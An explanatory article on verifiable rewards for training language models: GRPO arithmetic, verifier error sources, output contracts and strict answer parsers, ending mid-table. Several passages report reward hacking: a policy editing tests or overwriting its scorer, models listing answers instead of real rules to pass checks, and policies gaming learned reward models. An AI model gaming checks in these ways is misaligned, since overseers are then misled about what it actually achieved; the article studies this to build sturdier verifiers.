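# Designing verifiable rewards for training language models: programmatic checks, strict answer parsers and episode logs

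## How a program's verdict trains a language model

A verifiable reward is a score that a computer program gives to a language model's output during training. For a mathematics problem, the program might compare the model's final answer with a stored one. For a programming task, it might run the model's code against a set of tests. A correct output usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the training software uses these scores to adjust the model without anyone having to read the output. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most open reasoning models now rely on it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the errors such programs make.

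RLVR is a form of post-training, which follows pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer a question well, and post-training supplies that tendency. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional post-training as two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Imitation requires somebody to write out a good solution to every problem, whereas reinforcement learning only requires a way to recognise one. When the problem has a short final answer, checking an answer can be as simple as comparing two strings.

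Suppose a model is given the problem "Ana rolls two fair dice. What is the probability that the product of the two numbers is even? Put the final answer in `\boxed{}`." The product is odd only when both dice are odd, which happens a quarter of the time, so the developers store 3/4 as the reference answer. The instruction about the box is part of the output contract, the written rule for where the answer must appear and which forms of it count.

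### One update, step by step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The most common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A GRPO update starts with the policy attempting the same problem several times. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The verifier is the whole program that turns an output into a reward. If three rollouts in a group of eight end with 3/4 in the box and the other five end with something else, the verifier returns 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

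GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, using a formula that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage is how many standard deviations a rollout's reward lies above or below the group mean. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and $k$ of the group's $G$ rollouts are correct, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For three correct out of eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}/8$, about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero.

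The last step changes the policy's parameters. For each rollout, the software divides the text's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that produced it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Raising the total of these products makes text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping and a penalty term keep the step small. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1, and the penalty lowers the total as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

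In the version of GRPO that scores only final outcomes, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. A rollout that reasons soundly about the dice but makes an error in the last line gets −0.77 on every token, while one that guesses 3/4 gets +1.29 on every token, including those of its bad reasoning. Bay and Yearick (2026) write in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that GRPO "does not decide truth by itself". The formula uses the list of rewards and not the mathematics in the rollouts, so any information in the update about right and wrong has to come from those rewards.

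Rare outcomes get large advantages, as the arithmetic for other groups of eight makes clear.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | none | none |

In the bottom row there is nothing to compare, and the group is silent: it gives no learning signal.

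Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation, a choice that changes how much weight each question gets but not the verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the rollouts mostly agree. Some researchers have therefore proposed dropping it, though this gives less weight to hard questions that the policy solves only occasionally. Bay and Yearick calculate the size of the effect. With the division, the update for one prompt equals the group's standard deviation times a direction pointing from the incorrect rollouts toward the correct ones. Without it, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation. For the same direction, a prompt with one success in eight then gets an update 44% as large as that of an evenly split prompt, compared with 66% under plain GRPO.

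### Where the method came from and what it replaced

Before RLVR, the reward in post-training usually came from a learned reward model. People choose which of two outputs they prefer, a second neural network learns to predict those preferences, and its prediction becomes the reward. Training a language model on this reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The name RLVR dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe. The recipe keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a deterministic function that gives a fixed reward (10, in that project) for a correct completion and 0 for anything else. The team trained on about 30,000 prompts, drawn from grade-school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that code can check. They used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional network to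 predict the expected reward instead of using a group average. The gains were modest. Their 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3 to 87.6 on the word problems (a benchmark called GSM8K) and from 42.0 to 43.7 on the competition problems (MATH), while the 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score did not change. The team also credited earlier work that had used answer matching as a reward for mathematics alone.

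DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pre-trained model without supervised fine-tuning, using GRPO and only rule-based rewards. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or roughly 5.3 million scored rollouts, which is more than human graders could have kept up with.

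GRPO does not require a verifier, since the source of the reward is a separate choice from the algorithm that uses it. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with scores from a learned reward model, although that model's training labels came from checking answers by rule.

A learned reward model can score qualities that nobody knows how to check with a program. Guo and colleagues used one for helpfulness when they trained the full DeepSeek-R1, building it from 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had judged. As training went on, the reward model's score kept rising while the policy's performance on programming contests fell. This is reward hacking, the usual problem with learned reward models, in which the policy finds outputs that score well but aren't what the developers wanted. Guo and colleagues limited the preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps in that stage of training.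 For reasoning tasks they avoided neural reward models, citing both reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain such a model. The Tülu team tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's and found the combination noisier, and worse on GSM8K, than the verifier alone.

A program avoids some of this trouble, but it can judge far fewer tasks. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their training data because it was too hard to determine whether the proofs were correct, and they name writing as a task where a dependable reward is difficult to build. As Gupta and Joshi put it, "a verifier is not an oracle", and a program can give the wrong verdict even on tasks it can check.

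### Inside the verifier

A verifier for short answers first finds the box in the rollout and extracts its contents. It then normalises the extracted text, which means rewriting it in a standard form, for instance by removing spaces or turning the LaTeX fraction `\frac{3}{4}` into `3/4`. Next it compares the result with the reference answer, either character by character or by testing whether the two are mathematically equal, and outputs a number. For a programming task, the verifier instead extracts the code, runs it on the test inputs and checks the output.

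Each stage can change the outcome for the dice problem. A rollout ending in `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}` passes if the normalisation handles LaTeX and fails a plain string comparison if it does not. A rollout ending in `\boxed{0.75}` needs a numerical comparison. If a rollout ends with "so the probability is 3/4" and no box, a parser that requires the box finds no answer to compare. Some parsers are looser, such as the *Tulu 3* verifier for GSM8K, which takes the final number in the response. A crude version of that rule applied to the dice problem could extract the 4 from 3/4.

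A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong output that it rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 3/4. If the contract accepts any equivalent number, rejecting 0.75 is a false negative. If the contract allows only one answer and a rollout boxes 1/2 and later 3/4, rewarding it because one box matches is a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that are rewarded, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that are not. Because these rates have different denominators, a verifier can have a low rate of one error and a high rate of the other.

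Both definitions depend on what the designer meant by "correct". A lucky guess of 3/4 is a true positive if only the final answer has to be right, but a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. No improvement to the comparison stage will catch that false positive.

A verifier error also changes the advantages of the other rollouts in the group, because advantages are relative. If one of the five zero-reward rollouts above had boxed 0.75, a correct verifier would have accepted it, counted four successes and given that rollout an advantage of +1.00. Instead it gets −0.77, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. The three rollouts that did pass get +1.29 instead of +1.00.

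### Four places where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi locate the sources of error at four points in the training loop.

The reference answers can be wrong or incomplete. If somebody mistakenly typed 1/4 into the answer key for the dice problem, even a flawless comparison would reward the wrong rollouts. HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, has incorrect reference solutions for 11% of its problems.

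A program's verdict also depends on how it extracts the answer and how it is configured. While building their evaluation, the Tülu team found that models often ignored the requested answer format. When they replaced a parser that looked for one format with one that tried three, the same models' scores on MATH sometimes rose by up to 10 points. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the reference.

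The test suite itself may also not test enough. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. When another language model acts as the judge, it can fail in stranger ways, and some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

Fourth, if the policy can run code where the tests are stored, it may be able to edit the tests or overwrite the program that scores it. Gupta and Joshi report a training run of this kind with a small model, Phi-4-mini, in which 99.9% of attempts ended up exploiting the evaluator and only 1.2% solved the problem. A better answer key or comparison rule would not have helped, because the fault lay in what the policy was allowed to modify.

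### What "objective" and "reproducible" can mean

Guo and colleagues describe running code against test cases as producing "objective feedback on correctness". The feedback is objective in the sense that it depends on the output, the reference and the program, and not on a grader's mood or fatigue. But it also depends on the choices of the people who selected the problem, wrote the answer key, decided which forms to accept and picked the tests. A verifier that wrongly rejects 0.75 will reject it every time, and this consistency arguably makes the mistake worse, because a policy can learn to work around a regular error but not a random one.

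"Reproducible" also has a narrow meaning here. An unchanged, deterministic verifier gives the same stored output the same reward every time. Reproducing the output itself is harder, because training deliberately samples at random, and turning off that randomness may not be enough. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives different outputs for the same input when the batch size changes, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The researchers fixed the batch size at 128 to keep their evaluations consistent.

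Keeping the verifier unchanged is also easy to get wrong. In the audit of mathematics verifiers, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. When a verifier executes code, a time limit can turn a pass into a fail on a slower machine. A stored reward of 1 for the dice problem can therefore be checked only if the exact text of the rollout, the reference answer, and the verifier's version and settings are stored with it.

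## Choosing the task and specifying a correct answer

Some wrong verdicts come from the task rather than the verifier's code. A question may have two right answers when the key lists only one, or so few possible answers that a guess is often marked correct. Developers can prevent many of these problems before writing a parser by choosing questions carefully and writing down what counts as correct.

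### Questions with one checkable answer

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, assembled about 251,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, starting from 643,374 public problems. They wanted problems with a single correct answer that is hard to guess and has a closed form (a number or formula, not a proof). Their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 problems with several parts and 40,509 requests for proofs, with some overlap. A problem with several parts has several answers, so it cannot be graded against one boxed value. For their largest source, they also dropped every problem whose written solution did not contain exactly one boxed answer.

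A question can have one stored answer and still be badly specified. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem asking whether there is a fraction equal to 7/13 whose numerator and denominator differ by 24. The stored answer is 28/52, but the answer to the question as worded is "yes". Asking for the fraction would remove the ambiguity. The dice problem doesn't have this ambiguity because it asks for a single number.

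### When guessing pays

Suppose a policy picks at random among four options. If $p$ is the chance that one guess is right and $G$ is the size of the group, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With $p = 0.25$ and $G = 8$, about 10% of groups have no correct guesses and almost none have all eight correct, so about 90% are mixed. GRPO treats them like any other mixed group. With two correct guesses, the average number, the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, although none of the eight contains useful reasoning.

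| Equally likely answers | Chance that one guess is right | Groups of 8 with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 57.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

If the correct option sits in a random position, this luck averages out over many questions and no letter gains an edge. But each update still carries the noise, and a policy that skips the reasoning gives up less reward than it would on an open question. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, cite an earlier medical project in which models learned to go straight to an answer. They write the chance that a rollout with flawed reasoning picks the correct option as

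$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ covers everything else that favours the correct option, such as wrong options that are easy to eliminate. Suppose 20% of rollouts reason validly and always choose correctly, while the rest guess among four options. The verifier then rewards 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of rollouts, and half of those rewards go to flawed reasoning. With ten options, the share of rewards that go to flawed reasoning drops to about 29%.

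Adding options lowers the guessing rate, but wrong options that nobody would pick seem to do more damage than a high guessing rate. Guo, Ge and colleagues took MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, and trained two models on versions with fewer. On average, a model did best when the test had as many options as its training questions, so part of the apparent benefit of ten options came from matching the test. When trained on questions with the correct answer and only one wrong option, Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% on the ten-option test if the wrong option was the weakest, 46.7% if it was chosen at random and 47.0% if it was the strongest. Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern, scoring 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%.

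Many developers avoid the problem by rewriting multiple-choice questions as open ones. Albalak and colleagues converted about 47,000, and *FEVO* (2025), which describes a language model for finance, reports doing the same because a small answer space encourages guessing. Rewriting can change a question's meaning, and it discards wrong options that an expert may have designed around a common misconception. It also doesn't work for a question like "Which of the following is true?", which means little without its options.

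A policy can also guess the answer to an open-ended question. If the question asks for the probability that the product of two fair dice is even, the answer is 3/4, and a policy that has learned to write familiar fractions will sometimes get it right. Finding the probability that the product is divisible by 6 requires similar counting, but the answer is 5/12, which is a less likely guess.

### The output contract

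The instruction "Put the final answer in `\boxed{}`" does not specify, for example, whether 75% is acceptable or what happens if a rollout boxes two different numbers. A fuller contract for the dice problem might look like this.

| Matter | Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The answer goes in `\boxed{}`, and text outside it does not count | `\boxed{3/4}` | "so the probability is 3/4" with no box |
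| Type | One number, as a fraction or decimal, not necessarily in lowest terms | `\frac{3}{4}`, `27/36`, `0.75` | `1-1/4`, "three quarters" |
| Units | A plain number from 0 to 1 | `0.75` | `75%` |
| Rounding | Exact value only | `0.75` | `0.8` |
| Two answers | All boxes must contain the same text | `3/4` boxed twice | `1/2` boxed first, then `3/4` |

A developer could also reasonably accept percentages, or count only the last box so that the policy can correct an earlier answer. Accepting any matching box would be a mistake, because a policy could then box 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and get the reward if any one of them was correct.

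When the exact answer has no short decimal form, the prompt should specify the form to use. For 5/12, it can ask for a fraction or for a decimal rounded to three places (0.417). The verifier should accept only answers that meet that specification. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers within a fixed relative error of the true value. By about step 50, the verifier was rewarding nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with an exact verifier.

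All of these rules belong in the prompt. The dice problem becomes: "Ana rolls two fair six-sided dice. What is the probability that the product of the two numbers is even? Give the exact value as one number between 0 and 1, written as a fraction or a decimal, without a percent sign. Put it in `\boxed{}`. If you use more than one box, they must all contain the same text."

Suppose the prompt didn't say to omit the percent sign, but the verifier still rejected answers that included it. In a group of eight rollouts, six solve the problem, but four of those six write 75%. The verifier accepts only the other two, which get an advantage of +1.73. The four correct rollouts with a percent sign get −0.58, the same as the two that got the mathematics wrong. The policy may eventually learn to drop the sign by trial and error, but that takes updates that one sentence in the prompt could have made unnecessary,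 and the policy may carry the habit over to prompts that want a percentage. If all eight rollouts write 75%, they get the same reward, so the group gives the policy no training signal.

A clearly specified answer format does not prevent guessing, however. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) has a model compare two responses and put A in the answer box if the first is better or B if the second is. The prompt specifies where to put the answer and which two values are accepted, but a model that guesses at random still earns the reward half the time.

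Contracts also work for answers more complicated than a number. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, half of which require an explicit object such as a colouring or a tiling. The model writes the object in a prescribed format between a pair of tags, and a Python verifier reads only that part. The researchers check that the original problem, the instruction and the verifier's code still specify the same task. They then pass a known correct object through the verifier by the same route as a model's output and reject the task if it fails. This check takes almost no effort, and it would catch a dice verifier that could not read its own stored 3/4. In programming tasks, the tests act as part of the specification, so they also need to be compared with the prompt.

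### Checking the property that matters

The opposite mismatch occurs when the prompt asks for something that the verifier never checks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied it with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels. In a minimal example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car, which in the puzzle's notation is

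`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

Comparing the model's output with a stored rule would reject many correct answers, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The usual verifier instead applies the output to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether the predicted labels are right. An output of just `eastbound(train0).` also predicts the right labels, so it passes even though it contains no general rule.

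Helff and colleagues added a second check, which they call isomorphic verification. It renames the trains and cars, so `train0` becomes `t1`, but keeps the colours and other attributes, and then applies the model's original output to the renamed puzzle. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the list fails because the renamed puzzle has no `train0`. An output that passes the ordinary check but fails the second one counts as a shortcut.

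The researchers tried this on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. On the hardest level, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano took the shortcut on 184 of 250 puzzles and found a real rule on about 3%. The ordinary check alone would have credited it with about 77%. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut on 59 of the hardest puzzles at high reasoning effort and on none at low. Some outputs presented the list as a rule, for instance by making a train eastbound if it contained any of several named cars.

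Models that the researchers classed as not trained with RLVR never took the shortcut. This comparison is limited because OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so the researchers had to presume which of them had undergone RLVR. Two Olmo 3 models, which were certainly trained with RLVR, also produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

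A controlled training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in the verifier that supplied the reward. In the run with the ordinary verifier, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic reward stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the run that trained on the isomorphic check, the gap stayed near zero. The verifier is therefore the likely cause, although the experiment covered only one model and one family of puzzles.

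Renaming blocks only one shortcut. The task is to find a minimal rule that captures the underlying pattern, but neither check measures length or generality. A long rule that describes each eastbound train by its combination of colours and shapes would still pass after renaming. Testing rules on trains that were not in the prompt would catch many of these.

### Wrong reference answers

Even a good question with a complete contract trains the model wrongly if its stored answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer to the dice problem is 3/4, but the stored answer is 1/4. In a group of eight rollouts, three box 3/4, two box 1/4 and three box something else. The two that match the key get +1.73, and the three correct ones get −0.58. The error repeats every time the question comes up.

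Some researchers had concluded that such errors matter little. One team reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 5% of one trained on clean labels on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The wrong labels were answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic check had marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some had been marked incorrect because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the check missed an equivalent answer in a different format.

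They therefore re-verified the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer to each problem, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong label with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that the checker had not matched. The researchers read samples of 100 judgements, revised the judge's instructions where they found mistakes, and drew a fresh sample. The final sample contained no errors. They removed 16.4% of the labels as correct or possibly correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

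The apparent robustness disappeared when Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on data containing increasing shares of the cleaned-up wrong labels. Accuracy fell steadily, from 1.5% below clean training when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8% below when all of them were. They found no safe level of error. Training on only wrong labels did no better than rewarding any output that contained a boxed answer. Random numbers used as labels did even more harm, leaving the model worse than before training.

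None of this showed in the training reward. The wrong labels came from the same model that was being trained on them, so the policy could reproduce them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data.

Changing the training algorithm did not help much. With half the labels wrong, the researchers tried five alternatives to plain GRPO. None beat it by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all five ended 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with clean labels. One of them, PGFC, corrects the update for a known error rate, and the researchers gave it the true rate. But its derivation assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, while a wrong label is attached to a particular question. The error rate does not identify which labels are wrong, so the correction cannot distinguish a rollout that matches a wrong label from one that matches a correct label.

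Re-verification supplies that missing information, and a second experiment gives direct evidence that it helps. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset in which a model translates questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They found and fixed errors in 372 examples, or 62%. Five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters all did better after training on the corrected set, by 5.7% to 12.1%. PGFC on the uncorrected set remained 5.1% to 16.3% behind. Correcting a quarter of a million examples by hand is not feasible.

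Albalak and colleagues used a filter that took less work on most of their sources. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from a small Llama model and a handful from a much larger one, and kept the problem if any solution matched the stored answer. They acknowledge that the filter can discard hard problems whose stored answer is correct and keep easy ones whose stored answer is a common mistake. It would probably pass many of Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, since a model produced them. It would be nearly useless on four-option questions, because 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the stored letter, whether or not it is correct.

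### Generating questions together with their answers

A program that writes the question can also compute the answer, which avoids most annotation errors. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, offer a library of more than 100 such generators, each with its own verifier, covering subjects from algebra to games. Parameters such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word control the difficulty. The designers also aimed for large solution spaces, to make guessing and other shortcuts less rewarding. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 similar environments. One of them is sorting, which an ordinary program does faster and more reliably than any language model, but the task is meant to train the model's reasoning, and the sorted list is used only to check it.

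A generator for the dice problem could choose a number of sides $n$, go through all $n^2$ pairs and calculate the fraction with an even product. Six sides give 27/36, or 3/4, and five sides give 16/25. This avoids annotators' typing errors, but a bug in the generator could make many answers wrong. Comparing the results with a second method, such as subtracting the square of the fraction of odd faces from 1, can help catch such bugs.

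Correct answers also need to vary between questions. Ordinary dice have 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 20 sides. These numbers are all even, so half the faces are odd and the probability is always 3/4. A generator restricted to ordinary dice would produce questions that look different but share one answer, and a policy could earn full reward by writing 3/4 every time. Tabulating the answers from a few thousand generated questions would show this.

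It is still unclear whether training on generated puzzles improves performance on other problems. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. On the competition problems in MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On the word problems in GSM8K, both models gained half a point, less than the standard error. Stojanovski and colleagues also say that generators can't easily cover subjects that need extensive knowledge or creativity, or whose answers have no fixed structure. When such a subject does have checkable answers, developers still depend on answer keys that people write and verify.

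## Writing a strict answer parser

The output contract for the dice problem requires one exact number between 0 and 1 in `\boxed{}`, with the same text in every box. The verifier's parser applies these rules to the text of a rollout. It returns a value to compare with the reference answer and a parse status that records whether parsing succeeded and, if not, why. A strict parser returns a value only when the output meets the contract, whereas a lenient parser falls back on a guess, such as the last number in the text.

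### From text to value

Many reasoning models write their reasoning between a pair of tags and put the answer after the closing tag. The parser should first discard everything up to the closing tag, because policies often try out answers while they reason. If a problem asks for the probability of an even product, for example, a policy might box 1/4, the probability of an odd product, in its reasoning and then box 3/4 after the tag. A parser that searched the whole text would find two conflicting answers. Prime Intellect's *Reference*, the documentation for the open-source library verifiers, lists a parser that keeps only the text after the reasoning. If the closing tag is missing, the parser should return a failure rather than search the reasoning for an answer. The prompt should also specify that only boxes after the reasoning count.

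Next, the parser finds every box. A search pattern that stops at the first closing brace would turn `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}` into `\frac{3`. The parser therefore has to count braces, adding one at each opening brace and subtracting one at each closing brace until the count returns to zero. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a counter like this.

The status is "no marker" if there is no box, and "conflicting answers" if there are several boxes with different contents. The parser should assign the status without access to the reference answer, since otherwise it could choose whichever box matches.

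Finally, the entire contents of the box have to match a small grammar. For the dice problem, this is enough:

```
number   = integer | decimal | fraction
integer  = one or more digits
decimal  = optional digits, ".", one or more digits
fraction = integer "/" integer | "\frac{" integer "}{" integer "}"
```

In Python, `re.fullmatch` tests the whole string, while `re.search` looks for a match anywhere inside it. The difference is important because a search would extract 3/4 from a box containing "3/4 or 1/4", and 75 from a box containing "75%". The full parser is short:

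```
parse(output, hit_token_limit):
    if hit_token_limit:            return none, "truncated"
    if closing tag is missing:     return none, "malformed"
    answer = text after the closing tag
    boxes  = contents of each \boxed{...} in answer, counting braces
    if any box is never closed:    return none, "malformed"
    if there are no boxes:         return none, "no marker"
    if the boxes differ:           return none, "conflicting answers"
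    value = read_number(boxes[0])  # whole text, nonzero denominator
    if value is none:              return none, "malformed"
    return value, "parsed"
```

The status "parsed" doesn't mean that the answer is right. A rollout that boxes 1/4 parses successfully and then fails the comparison.

### Why the parser should report a reason

A reward of 0 could mean that the policy got the mathematics wrong, left out the box or ran out of tokens, and each needs a different fix. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K with several limits on output length. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of the outputs hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% hit it and accuracy was 93.18%. Without a "truncated" status, the low accuracy at 256 tokens would look like poor arithmetic.

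Researchers differ on what to do with a truncated output that already contains a boxed answer. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) scores whatever final answer is present. The pseudocode rejects the output because the policy might have gone on to box something else. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) accepts boxed answers in truncated outputs but does not apply its lenient fallback for unboxed answers to them.

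A separate status also prevents the verifier from scoring a failed parse as an answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared nine answer extractors from public code. When they find no answer, they return nothing, an empty string, the text "[invalid]", a run of punctuation or the entire response, depending on the extractor. Lyu scored multiple-choice answers by their first character, so an entire response beginning with "Answer" counted as option A. One extractor gave base models credit for a correct answer in this way on 7.0% of their outputs, although Lyu was using it outside its original setting.

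*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which compares small models on mathematics, separates these cases with four labels: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure (there is output but no usable answer) and hard failure (the request timed out or crashed). The last label matters in training too, because a server crash is not evidence of how well the policy does mathematics.

### Six rollouts and three parsers

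The table below applies three parsers to six possible endings for the dice problem. One takes the first number in the text, one takes the last number, and one is the strict parser above. All three parse 3/4 as a single number. The verifier then compares each result with the reference answer, 3/4.

| End of the rollout | First number | Last number | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are odd with probability 1/4, so the answer is `\boxed{3/4}`." | 1/4, false negative | 3/4, accepted | 3/4, accepted |
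| "The answer is `\boxed{3/4}`. That is 27 outcomes out of 36." | 3/4, accepted | 36, false negative | 3/4, accepted |
| "3/4 seems too high, so the answer is `\boxed{1/2}`." | 3/4, false positive | 1/2, rejected | 1/2, rejected |
| "The answer is `\boxed{1/4}`, since an odd product has probability 3/4." | 1/4, rejected | 3/4, false positive | 1/4, rejected |
| "The answer is `\boxed{1/2}` or `\boxed{3/4}`." | 1/2, rejected | 3/4, false positive | conflicting answers, rejected |
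| "The answer is 3/4." | 3/4, accepted | 3/4, accepted | no marker, rejected |

Both lenient parsers produce false positives and false negatives. The strict parser's only questionable decision is the rejection in the last row. This is correct under the contract, which requires a box, but it is a false negative if the developer only wants to know whether the policy can solve the problem.

The false positive rate of lenient rules depends on the outputs. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) gives an example in which the correct answer is 2, the model writes "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls", and a rule-based extractor takes the 2. The researchers found only a handful of such cases across all their models, but those models weren't rewarded for exploiting the extractor. In training, a policy that gets a reward for such a sentence becomes more likely to write similar ones.

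### What each check catches

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured the effect of adding these checks one at a time. The study uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs to find its bugs. Ray wrote verifiers for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls, in which a model outputs a function's name and arguments in JSON, a text format made of named fields, to have the function run. For each kind of task, Ray ran two verifiers on the same outputs, one with ordinary programming mistakes deliberately included and one that was stricter.

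| Task | Bug | Buggy verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Loose extraction | Takes the first number anywhere | Takes the marked final answer |
| Mathematics | Missing marker | Accepts an unmarked answer | Requires "Final answer:" or a box |
| Mathematics | Contradiction | Ignores conflicting final answers | Rejects them |
| Mathematics | Loose tolerance | Accepts a nearby wrong number | Allows only a tiny difference |
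| JSON | Keys only | Checks that the required fields exist | Also checks the tool name and values |
| JSON | Extra fields | Ignores them | Rejects them |
| JSON | Duplicate keys | Keeps one of the values | Detects the duplicate |
| JSON | Embedded object | Pulls JSON out of surrounding text | Requires exactly one JSON object |
| Code | Visible tests only | Runs only the tests the model can see | Adds hidden tests |
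| Code | Printed answers | Accepts the expected text on the screen | Checks the function's return value |
| Code | No time limit | Can hang on an infinite loop | Stops the program |

Duplicate keys are easy to overlook because most JSON parsers silently accept them. Suppose the dice contract asked for JSON and a rollout ended with `{"answer": "1/4", "answer": "3/4"}`. This is equivalent to boxing two answers, but Python's standard parser keeps only the last value for a repeated key, so the verifier would receive 3/4 and reward it. The resulting dictionary has no trace of the duplicate, so the check has to happen during parsing. In Python, for example, the `object_pairs_hook` option gives access to the full list of keys and values before the dictionary is built.

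Ray repeated the fuzzing with ten random seeds. For each seed, the mathematics set had 120 wrong outputs and 80 correct ones, while the 500 tool calls and 100 programs were all wrong. Adding the checks in order reduced the false-positive rate as follows.

| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: first number anywhere | 100 of 120 | 0.833 |
| + required marker | 28 of 120 | 0.233 |
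| + contradiction check | 28 of 120 | 0.233 |
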